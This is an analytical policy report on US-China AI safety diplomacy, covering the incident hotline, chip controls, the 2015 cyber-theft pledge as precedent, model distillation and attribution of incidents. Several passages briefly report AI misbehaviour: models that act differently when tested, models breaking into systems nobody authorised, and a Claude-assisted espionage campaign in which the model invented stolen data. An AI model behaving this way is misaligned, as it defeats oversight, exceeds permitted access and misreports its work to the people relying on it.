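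The demand for equal rules is awkward for both countries. Bessent said in the same week that everything American companies had done with the government on safety was voluntary, so Washington could hardly have shown that it audited them. On the Chinese side, Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Officials still discussed AI in New York three weeks after the post, though there is no sign that Washington had met the demand. It therefore looks more like an opening bid than a requirement, and it may not have come from the government, which could easily disown a broadcaster's social media post.

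### Who defines a serious incident

The demand for equal standing has its most practical effect on the incident channel. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the commentator Wang Zhiyuan argues that the two governments have settled the meetings but not when the channel should be used. American media reported that it would cover only AI incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as sabotage by an out-of-control AI system, incidents involving weapons of mass destruction, leaks of technology and attacks on critical facilities. The agreed text leaves open whether each side decides for itself which incidents qualify or both decide together. Wang says that if one side writes the definition, it can use the channel whenever it likes.

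Wang's example shows why China might care. He retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. A false intelligence report doesn't fit neatly into any of the examples in the American accounts. The United States might have had no duty to tell China about the incident under a definition based on rogue models and terrorists.

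Wang suggests that CNN's story, published on 18 September, prompted the agreement on the channel, because the New York talks took place two days later. The timing is weak evidence for that, and Xiao Qian had already called for such a channel in May. Wang also says that China has accepted the dialogue but not the hotline, although the text he quotes from the Chinese ministry commits both sides to establishing one. His point that no Chinese agency had publicly taken charge of it is better supported. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

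Even the name of the technology is in dispute. When asked about "super intelligence", the Chinese ministry replied that it respected the American wording. Wang reads this as politely declining to adopt it.

### The United Nations and the small circles

China wants the United Nations to be the main place where countries make rules for AI. On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position, since it had long favoured broad multilateral rules and the new bilateral dialogue looked closer to the narrow American approach. Guo welcomed the dialogue and repeated China's support for the UN's role, but did not explain how the two fit together, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

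One motive is influence. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Beijing hopes a UN process will keep the American government and companies from dominating the rules, and will appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI companies. The United States prefers to work with the G7, which doesn't include China. In November 2026, after Washington signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", as Zeng's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports.

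The complaint about American clubs is accurate, but China has also been building a group outside the UN, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. It has 29 founding signatories, but the United States, Europe and Japan all stayed away, according to Huxiu's article.

### Relief from chip controls

China-US Focus reported that the Chinese delegation in Geneva protested against the chip controls and proposed joint research projects. Neither was likely to succeed, because the Americans feared military use of the chips, and the same fear ruled out developing AI together.

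Accounts differ on whether this ruined the meeting. Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) says that China's delegates were foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, but that the science ministry, the internet regulator and two other agencies with technical responsibilities also took part. This weakens the American account but doesn't refute it, because the department in charge handles relations with the United States, not the technology.

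The Fudan report calls Geneva a "pivotal step" and blames the lack of a second round on the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. It does not address the eight months after Geneva when Biden was still president and there was no second round either.

By 2026 the chip dispute was no longer simply about China wanting more chips. The Fudan report says Washington approved sales of the H200, an advanced but second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips each. The rules required a payment to the US government from each sale and sent the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. The report says China is unlikely to accept such "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave another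 explanation, saying Beijing had yet to decide how much of its market to protect for Chinese chipmakers. Those chipmakers already had more than 41% of domestic AI chip shipments in 2025.

The two explanations are compatible. Together they suggest that Beijing objects less to a shortage of American chips than to a supply that Washington can cut off at will. If so, an American offer of more chips in return for safety promises might achieve little.

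### The scholars' programmes

Chinese scholars are more concrete than the officials. Most work for state universities or think tanks, and much of what they publish in English is meant for foreign readers, so their views are not a direct guide to policy. But several had asked for official talks before the governments agreed to hold them. *China-US launch AI dialogue* records that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving Track I talks, and that in Munich the following month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

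Xiao Qian has set out the clearest agenda, in an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) starts with misuse by non-state actors, especially in cyberattacks and biology. Xiao suggests the two governments could name categories of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A regular technical working group could compare methods of evaluating models and reporting incidents. For emergencies, Xiao would begin with designated contact points in the relevant agencies. In May Xiao had also proposed scenario exercises, held jointly or in parallel.

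This agenda partly addresses the old cyber grievance. The Fudan report observes that Bessent's focus on non-state actors draws attention away from what the two states do to each other. Talks limited to terrorists and criminals would repeat the gap in the 2015 agreement and leave out the American operations that Beijing complains about. Xiao classifies the negative lists as a measure against misuse by non-state actors, but the lists are voluntary and criminals would not sign them, so if they restrained anyone, it would be the two governments.

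Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes more about nuclear weapons. In the centre's collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Sun proposes bringing Britain, France and Russia into the 2024 statement on human control, and later extending the principle to other strategic weapons. Experts could divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identify the risk at each. Sun would leave the definitions to Track II talks at first and not rush into detailed military negotiations.

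The centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of dialogue since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terminology. That work may have helped the experts understand each other, but the two governments still gave the technology different names in September.

#### Where they disagree

The scholars disagree most clearly about chips. The Fudan report calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue. Sun told the news agency AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. So far the governments have followed something like Sun's advice. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda in New York.

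The scholars also differ over how broad the talks should be and who should shape the rules. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, wants a short list of high-risk subjects, while Sun would add jobs, climate and ethics. An essay from Li Yan's think tank argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards a workable system. Cai warns against a closed club of technological powers, and Sun denies wanting a "G2". Cai also insists that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

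Xiao is unusual in faulting both governments. Washington asks for talks on shared risks while treating China's AI as a threat and adding sanctions. Beijing wants serious technical discussion but, as of early September, had published no agenda of its own, which left Americans to propose most of the topics. This weakens Chinese officials' complaint that Americans write the rules, since Beijing could publish its own proposed definitions.

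Xiao also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The new American chip limits just before the Shenzhen meeting went against that advice.

### What Chinese and American moderates both expect

These scholars and the American advocates of technical exchange propose similar next steps. Xiao and Singer both consider a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. An essay in China-US Focus calls "strategic mutual trust" unrealistic too, and recommends exchanging information about AI failures and discussing misuse without expecting the two countries to share values. Sun, MacCarthy and Schonander would all keep chips out of the talks. There is American interest in agreed definitions as well, as the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

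At a Brookings event in October, three American specialists described similarly modest aims, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now and suggested standards and guidelines instead. Sheehan wanted exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped the November round would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents.

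Chan also proposed a way around the dispute over definitions. The two sides could begin by discussing selected incidents that are already public, and decide later what they must disclose. This would give officials practice in talking about AI failures, but it would not have helped with the cargo ship, because CNN did not report that mistake until months after it happened.

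## Whether the 2015 cyber agreement changed behaviour

Moderates in both countries hope for small agreements without inspections. Obama and Xi made one in September 2015, when they pledged not to engage in commercial cyber theft, and it is the best-documented precedent for the AI talks. In the fullest public count, Chinese intrusions into company and government networks fell by more than four-fifths between 2013 and 2016. But most of that drop came before the pledge, and by 2018 American officials were saying that the theft had resumed.

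### The pledge and the threat behind it

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The ban covered trade secrets and similar business information, but applied only where a government acted "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

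The promise bound only governments, so a criminal hacker in Shanghai didn't violate it unless the state knowingly helped. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The promise also covered only theft over computer networks, so both countries could still recruit a rival's engineers or buy a company for its technology.

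The condition about intent exempted the most spying. A government could still steal a company's designs for its own military. *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* (Lin, 2018) explains that both governments wanted this exemption because neither was willing to give up stealing intellectual property for purposes other than commercial advantage. The agreement also didn't prohibit ordinary espionage. After hackers took records from the US government's personnel office earlier in 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (Segal, 2022) cites the remark as an example of American officials accepting this kind of spying.

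The pledge didn't mention attacks on power grids or other infrastructure either. Elsewhere in the fact sheet, the two governments welcomed a United Nations report that advised states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but they didn't promise each other to follow that advice. Their new ministerial dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a government had broken the pledge.

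Obama obtained the promise by threatening sanctions. In April 2015 he signed an order that allowed the US government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. By August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2018), Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. Obama kept the sanctions available after the deal and told reporters the question now was whether actions would follow the words.

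The threat is therefore a good explanation of why China made the promise. It is harder to establish whether either one reduced hacking.

### What FireEye counted

The main evidence comes from *Redline Drawn*, a 2016 report by FireEye, an American security company that owned Mandiant, which had exposed the Shanghai military unit in 2013. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which one of these groups had remotely entered a victim's network. The victims were American organisations in 182 cases, and the other 80 cases were spread over 25 countries or territories.

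FireEye also charted the number of intrusions active each month. The table combines Goldsmith's (2016) readings of that chart, from *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, with figures FireEye gave the following year in The Cipher Brief, a security news site.

| Period | Active intrusions in a month | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to early 2014 | 60–70 | Mandiant exposes the Shanghai unit; Xi begins his anti-corruption campaign |
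| Mid-2014 | Decline begins | The United States indicts five Chinese officers in May |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 | Obama authorises sanctions in April |
| Around September 2015 | About 24 | Obama threatens sanctions, then he and Xi make the pledge |
| Late 2015 to May 2016 | Fewer than 10 | China moves military hackers into a new force on 31 December |

The chart must include each intrusion in every month it lasted, so a year-long intrusion appears twelve times. Otherwise, five months at 60 intrusions each would exceed the total of 262. The monthly number could therefore fall because hackers were breaking into fewer new networks or because companies were expelling old intruders.

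FireEye's information came from breaches that clients hired it to investigate, networks it monitored for them, and its security products. It could not see intrusions at companies that used neither its services nor its products, and it acknowledged that its view of each region depended on how many customers it had there. Its count also missed intruders skilled enough to escape notice.

The company had reasons both to understate and to overstate the decline in Chinese activity. It sold protection against hackers, so reporting a decline had no obvious benefit for its sales. But it listed public exposure among the causes, and Mandiant's report was the most famous example, so a decline could make Mandiant's work look effective.

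The study also found that 13 of the groups had entered the networks of companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network and packed files about navigation software into archives, probably to steal them. Another installed a backdoor in the network of an American healthcare organisation.

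Few of these cases prove a violation, though they look bad for China. FireEye saw no data leave the semiconductor firms. Airlines and missile designers can both use navigation software, and FireEye conceded that it couldn't classify such a theft without knowing who used the data afterwards. It also doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups, which included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as government hackers. FireEye counted only how often hackers got in, but proving a violation would require showing that they took something, that the government knowingly backed them, and that it meant to help a business.

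### Why the hacking fell

The pledge can't have started a decline that began more than a year earlier. The table shows that about 70% of the fall had happened by September 2015. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, Chinese leaders could reduce some of the hacking when they had a reason to. The pledge more plausibly helped keep activity low afterwards. In The Cipher Brief, FireEye's author wrote that the agreement "locked in a trend" and that China had agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted. Nobody knows whether the hacking would have risen again without a public promise.

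American pressure fits the start of the decline much better, since the decline began within months of the five officers' indictment. The sanctions order came too late to explain the start, though it may have contributed to the second half of the decline. But the indictments did China almost no harm, because the officers were never likely to stand trial.

Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He had been centralising the armed forces and attacking corruption since he took power, and Chinese hacking groups were known for working for hire on the side. Some of the groups that stole from American companies also stole from Chinese ones, according to The Cipher Brief. Several analysts attribute the decline in hacking to the Strategic Support Force, a new branch that brought the military's hackers together. But China created it on the last day of 2015, when FireEye's count was already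 below ten, so the new command can't have caused the decline, though preparations for the reorganisation might have disrupted the hacking earlier.

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the agreement, suggests how exposure and reform could have worked together. In his account, Mandiant and the Justice Department told Xi in detail what some of his units were doing, perhaps including things he hadn't known about or approved. That would have helped him discipline them, so American accusations would have changed Chinese behaviour without penalising China much. This is a plausible account of why a largely symbolic indictment might matter, but it depends on what Xi knew in 2014, which outsiders can't check.

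The location of the attacks offers a partial test. A promise to Washington should have protected American companies most, while an internal clean-up should have reduced hacking everywhere. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and the other countries in its data, which favours the clean-up explanation. But Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. One group that FireEye tracked apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States after 2014 but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. These shifts could reflect a wish to avoid trouble with Washington or a move from commercial theft towards political and military spying, and 80 foreign cases are too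 few to tell which.

Better concealment probably also explains some of the decline. FireEye described the remaining hackers as fewer but "more focused, calculated". An American official later told reporters that state hackers were turning to widely available tools, which make it harder to prove who used them. But US intelligence agencies, which have sources besides company networks, still saw less Chinese activity in 2018 than before the pledge. The decline was therefore probably at least partly real, although the agencies can only report what they detect.

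Most of this evidence fits an account in which Xi was already bringing military hackers under control. In that account, American exposure of the hacking gave him information and made the old methods embarrassing, and the threat of sanctions then led him to publicly promise a change he had already begun.

### The return of the theft

The clearest breach involved Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three men from the company with hacking Moody's Analytics, the engineering company Siemens, and Trimble, which makes satellite positioning equipment. The charges covered hacking up to May 2017, well after the pledge. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) describes Boyusec as an apparent contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It also cites the prosecutors' statement that the technology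 stolen from Trimble "had no military applications", which removed the usual defence that the theft served a military purpose.

In July 2018, *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), a report by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, found that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. The centre's director called the improvement a "lull", according to Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America’s Business Secrets, US Officials Say*. In September, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, judged that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement. In December, the Justice Department charged two more men, whom it linked to the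 security ministry's Tianjin office, over a campaign that broke into companies that manage computer systems for others and used that access to reach the companies' customers.

The Ministry of State Security had taken over much of the industrial spying from the army, and its hackers were more skilled and harder to detect. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, therefore argues that counting attacks is the wrong test, because a few well-chosen thefts can do as much economic damage as many careless ones. That is a fair criticism of FireEye's chart, but economic damage is much harder to measure. A company may not know what it has lost, and the damage may appear years later in a competitor's product.

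#### How many cases broke the wording?

The Strategist's article, published by the same Australian institute five months before its breach finding, was more cautious. It found fairly few intrusions since 2015 that plainly broke the agreement. Most of the known targets were defence contractors or technology suppliers, and China could claim a security purpose for attacking them. Because the agreement covered only theft that a government "knowingly" supported, it may even have encouraged Beijing to use contractors it could disown. The article still called China's compliance "incomplete and imperfect at best".

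Lin found a similar problem in how people read the July report. The counterintelligence centre defined economic espionage without regard to the thief's purpose, so the pledge might have allowed much of the activity the report listed. Press reports did not distinguish between economic espionage in this broad sense and the theft that the pledge banned.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Boyusec's thefts from Trimble look like a breach if the state was behind them, and a few such cases are enough to show that China, or at least its security ministry, did not fully keep its promise. But most of what angered Americans in 2018 was spying that the US government had deliberately not prohibited in the agreement.

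#### Why it didn't last

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win credit for moving the work from easily detected military hackers to stealthier intelligence agencies. Or it may have kept its side until the Trump administration blocked Chinese investments and imposed tariffs, which left Chinese leaders with little to gain from restraint. The Boyusec case gives some support to the first explanation, because the alleged activity continued through the period before the trade war. But one contractor's conduct can't show what the leadership intended, and both explanations could be partly true.

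In *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, Burke (2021) adds that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Burke also blames the undefined boundary between commercial and security hacking. American officials then blurred that boundary further by describing economic security as national security, which gave China another argument for treating commercial secrets as legitimate targets.

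### What the pledge bought

The United States got at most two to three years of reduced hacking from a credible threat, a narrow promise and a leader who already wanted some of the change. Even that estimate assumes that the pledge kept hacking low after other factors had reduced it.

The agreement had some lasting diplomatic value. Two months later, the G20 adopted nearly the same words. This gave other governments a standard to cite, and more than a dozen of them supported or echoed the American accusations in December 2018. But Segal concluded in 2022 testimony that such accusations and indictments had neither deterred nor slowed Chinese operations.

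The promise also required little of the United States, since American officials did not have to give up anything they admitted doing. When China broke it, complying had not put the United States behind, as R Street feared complying with AI limits would. Washington did lose some time. It had held back the sanctions in 2015, and Segal and Laskai were still urging it to use them at the end of 2018.

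For the AI talks, this supports accepting a promise that takes little effort to secure while continuing to prepare for its failure, but it gives little reason to expect a promise to change something Chinese leaders want to continue.

### The distillation dispute

The closest AI equivalent of the old argument over trade secrets concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A company can also send a competitor's model huge numbers of questions and train on the answers, which may save it much of the expense of working out how to produce such answers itself.

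In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations in China and elsewhere of doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

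China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was a normal, neutral technique that American companies also used, and that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but also offered "constructive and professional discussions". Fudan University's AI governance centre sees the American campaign as an extension of old accusations of intellectual property theft.

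#### Could the 2015 wording work again?

If negotiators copied the 2015 text, each government would promise not to conduct or knowingly support the unauthorised distillation of AI models to give its companies an advantage. The negotiators would first have to agree on what "unauthorised" means. In 2015 both presidents condemned breaking into a company's network, and Xi said that China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets". Distillation, however, can begin with an ordinary customer account. According to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, the dispute between the two countries is over unauthorised extraction, since distillation itself is common practice. But the company that owns a model sets the terms for using it, so a ban on breaking those terms would let American companies decide what China had promised, and change it whenever they updated their terms.

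The promise would also bind the Chinese government rather than the companies that distil US models. Soldiers and state contractors carried out much of the hacking before 2015, so orders from Beijing could reduce it. AI companies, however, have their own commercial reasons to distil. They could carry on without the government breaking its promise, and showing a breach would require proof that officials had knowingly supported them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents on the practice. Such records might reveal state support, but Beijing could dispute their meaning.

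A condition about intent would cause the most trouble. Reuters found in July that researchers linked to China's military widely use distillation. A pledge that covered only distillation for commercial advantage would let them continue, although American officials probably worry more about them than about another low-cost commercial chatbot. A company's purpose would also be unclear, because the same model can write advertisements and help plan a military operation. Nobody could settle the question, because the American company with the best records of the suspicious accounts would also be the alleged victim and a competitor of the accused.

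Negotiators could do better by banning a method, whatever its purpose. Each government could promise that its agencies and contractors won't use false accounts or defeat safeguards to copy a model. An investigator would still have to trace the accounts, but wouldn't need to know what anyone planned to do with the results.

A narrower rule could ban breaking into a developer's network to steal a model's trained parameters. The 2015 pledge arguably covers this already, since the parameters are confidential business information. But the pledge applies only to theft intended to give companies a commercial advantage, and the thief could claim a military purpose, so a useful rule would have to drop the condition about intent. Both governments wanted that condition in 2015, and their intelligence services would have at least as much reason to want it for AI.

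#### Leverage without a willing leader

Washington has leverage over Chinese developers. In June 2026 it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October it still hadn't blacklisted anyone over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Obama did something similar in 2015, when he prepared sanctions and then held them back.

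The new limits on chips are different. If they remain whatever Chinese companies do about distillation, they impose a serious penalty but give those companies no reason to stop. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The limits may even encourage distillation. AsiaOne describes learning from American models as a way for China to offset its shortage of chips, so distillation becomes more valuable as Washington takes away more computing.

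American companies are making the practice harder without waiting for an agreement. Zhou reports that Anthropic no longer lets users alter earlier parts of a conversation, which is meant to make a model's reasoning harder to extract. Such measures could do more than a pledge, and they don't require anyone to judge the other side's intentions.

The largest difference from 2015 is that Beijing would find a ban on distillation harder to accept. Xi could renounce the theft of trade secrets without admitting that China had done it, and he already wanted tighter control of the military units involved. His government now openly defends distillation as good for the industry, so a ban would require it to reverse a public position and hold back companies it wants to succeed. That could change if Chinese developers begin to lose more from copying than they gain. A FireEye author made a similar prediction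 about patents in 2017, arguing that if China hoped to lead in technology, it would want other countries to respect its own claims.

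## How each side can tell who caused an incident

American prosecutors could charge the Boyusec hackers because investigators had connected named people to particular thefts. A promise about AI would also depend on attribution, which means working out who caused an incident. Hacking investigators now do this fairly well, though they rarely persuade the accused country. When a disease breaks out, investigators often can't tell whether anyone is to blame. AI incidents can raise both problems. In 2026, several developers admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' systems that nobody had told them to enter.

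### How investigators trace a hack

Investigators usually begin with technical traces, such as the intruders' code, the servers they used and the hours they worked. No single trace proves much, because hackers borrow each other's tools and rent servers in other countries. Investigators therefore compare several traces with those from earlier intrusions and look for a group that matches them all. They also consider the victims, since hackers who break into both jet-engine makers and Tibetan exile groups are probably working for a government with an interest in both. Intelligence agencies can add evidence from intercepted messages or the hackers' own computers, which may make investigators confident of who was responsible.

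Hackers also plant false clues. An attack disabled the organisers' network during the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its code resembled the work of a North Korean group. Researchers found that part of the resemblance was forged, and the US Justice Department later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

The most convincing evidence is often what a government least wants to publish. Segal writes that Washington at first hesitated to accuse China in public, partly because it feared revealing its technical measures. The accused can then dismiss whatever evidence is published, and Chinese officials have often called such accusations "unprofessional" and "unscientific". China and Russia also used the 2015 United Nations report to push back against public accusations. The report says that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough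 to blame its government, and that accusations "should be substantiated". This is technically sound, because hackers can route an attack through anyone's computers. It also helps a government that expects more accusations, because the report sets no standard for how much evidence is enough.

Washington has responded by recruiting allies to join its accusations. In July 2021 it blamed China's Ministry of State Security for hacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and Britain, Canada, the European Union and NATO joined in, though some were less direct about who was responsible. A joint accusation embarrasses Beijing more than an American one, but it isn't strong confirmation, because the allies may be relying on the same American intelligence.

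#### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft, the United States and four allied governments accused a Chinese state group, which Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, of entering the networks of American infrastructure operators, including some in Guam, a US territory with major military bases. In February 2024, American agencies said the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water companies. The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose largely from the targets. A water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so hackers who stay in its network for years probably want to be able to disrupt it. The 2024 warning by the head of US Cyber Command covered Volt Typhoon, according to China-US Focus.

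China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied with three reports in 2024. It argued that the traces matched a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the state group to win larger budgets. It also pointed to a leaked CIA tool that can insert foreign-language text into code. The tool is evidence that the CIA could forge clues, but not that anyone forged the ones in this case. The criminal explanation is also weak, because ransomware gangs want payment and these intruders apparently went years without asking for any.

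The accusation may have had more effect in private. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the infrastructure hacking to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. The remarks were indirect and the account came from American sources, so it is weak evidence that China admitted the hacking. But governments have little reason to admit hacking in public, so China's public denials don't show that it found the evidence unconvincing.

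China also accuses the United States of cyberattacks. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA employees and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. In March 2026, Mao Ning accused the United States of planting access in Chinese infrastructure, which is what the United States accuses China of doing in the Volt Typhoon case. Mao added that China had raised its concern through "multiple channels", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Outsiders can assess the American case better because agencies and security companies published technical details that others could check. Still, Snowden's documents gave China good reason to suspect the NSA when it finds an intruder in its systems.

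### Why outbreaks are harder

An outbreak may have no culprit. A pathogen can cause the same disease whether it spread from an animal, escaped from a laboratory or was released by an attacker, so the first patients look alike.

In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to test a way of keeping voters from a local election. The attack sickened 751 people. Health officials suspected careless food handlers. Investigators established that the group was responsible only after Rajneesh publicly accused his own aides the next year.

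A government can also hide an accident. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. American researchers then showed that most of the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on the same day.

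Genetic analysis can show which known strains a pathogen resembles, and sometimes that someone has altered it. But if a natural virus escapes from a laboratory freezer, its genes won't show that it was stored there. The best evidence would be the laboratory's own records and stored samples, which the suspect controls.

#### The origins of COVID-19

The dispute over COVID-19 shows why those records matter. The virus may have reached people from animals sold at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped during research in the city, which has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. Early known cases clustered around the market, and swabs from its stalls contained the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But the live wild animals were gone by the time officials took samples, and nobody has found an infected one. Nobody has produced evidence that the laboratory had the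 virus before the outbreak, either.

By early 2025 American intelligence agencies still disagreed about where the COVID-19 virus came from. Several leaned towards animals, with low confidence. The FBI leaned towards a laboratory with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department and the CIA did so with low confidence. All the agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, so they had largely ruled out an attack but had not settled whether there had been an accident.

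In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of work at Wuhan's laboratories. A guilty government would withhold such records, but so might officials who habitually suppress embarrassing information. The US and Chinese governments had already published their preferred answers. In April a White House website blamed a Wuhan laboratory, and a Chinese white paper suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States first.

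The dispute also damaged the laboratory cooperation that might have helped resolve it. In April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health ended a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years after it failed to hand over laboratory records. A presidential order in May 2025 stopped federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in China and several other countries.

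Cooperation was already declining in the years before COVID-19, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut its Beijing staff by more than two-thirds. Some unofficial work survived, including the Tianjin guidelines of 2021, but those guidelines gave neither government access to the other's laboratories.

### Hackers who use AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more familiar kind of incident, in which people direct an AI model to attack. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. People built and supervised the system, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The fullest outside account is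 Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*.

Some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, because Claude had invented some of the data and passwords it reported stealing. Their doubts bear on how alarming the case is, but not on who was responsible. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked for, so it had good evidence that people intended an attack. Its evidence about who those people were is harder to assess, because customers can lie about their identity and Anthropic published less detail than some experts wanted. Beijing also has a ready reason to dismiss the finding, since Anthropic has campaigned for tight controls on chip sales to China.

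Just Security points out that Anthropic could find and stop the group only because the group was using a proprietary model, which runs on systems its developer can monitor. The developer of an open-weight model gets no logs, so investigators must work from the victim's evidence.

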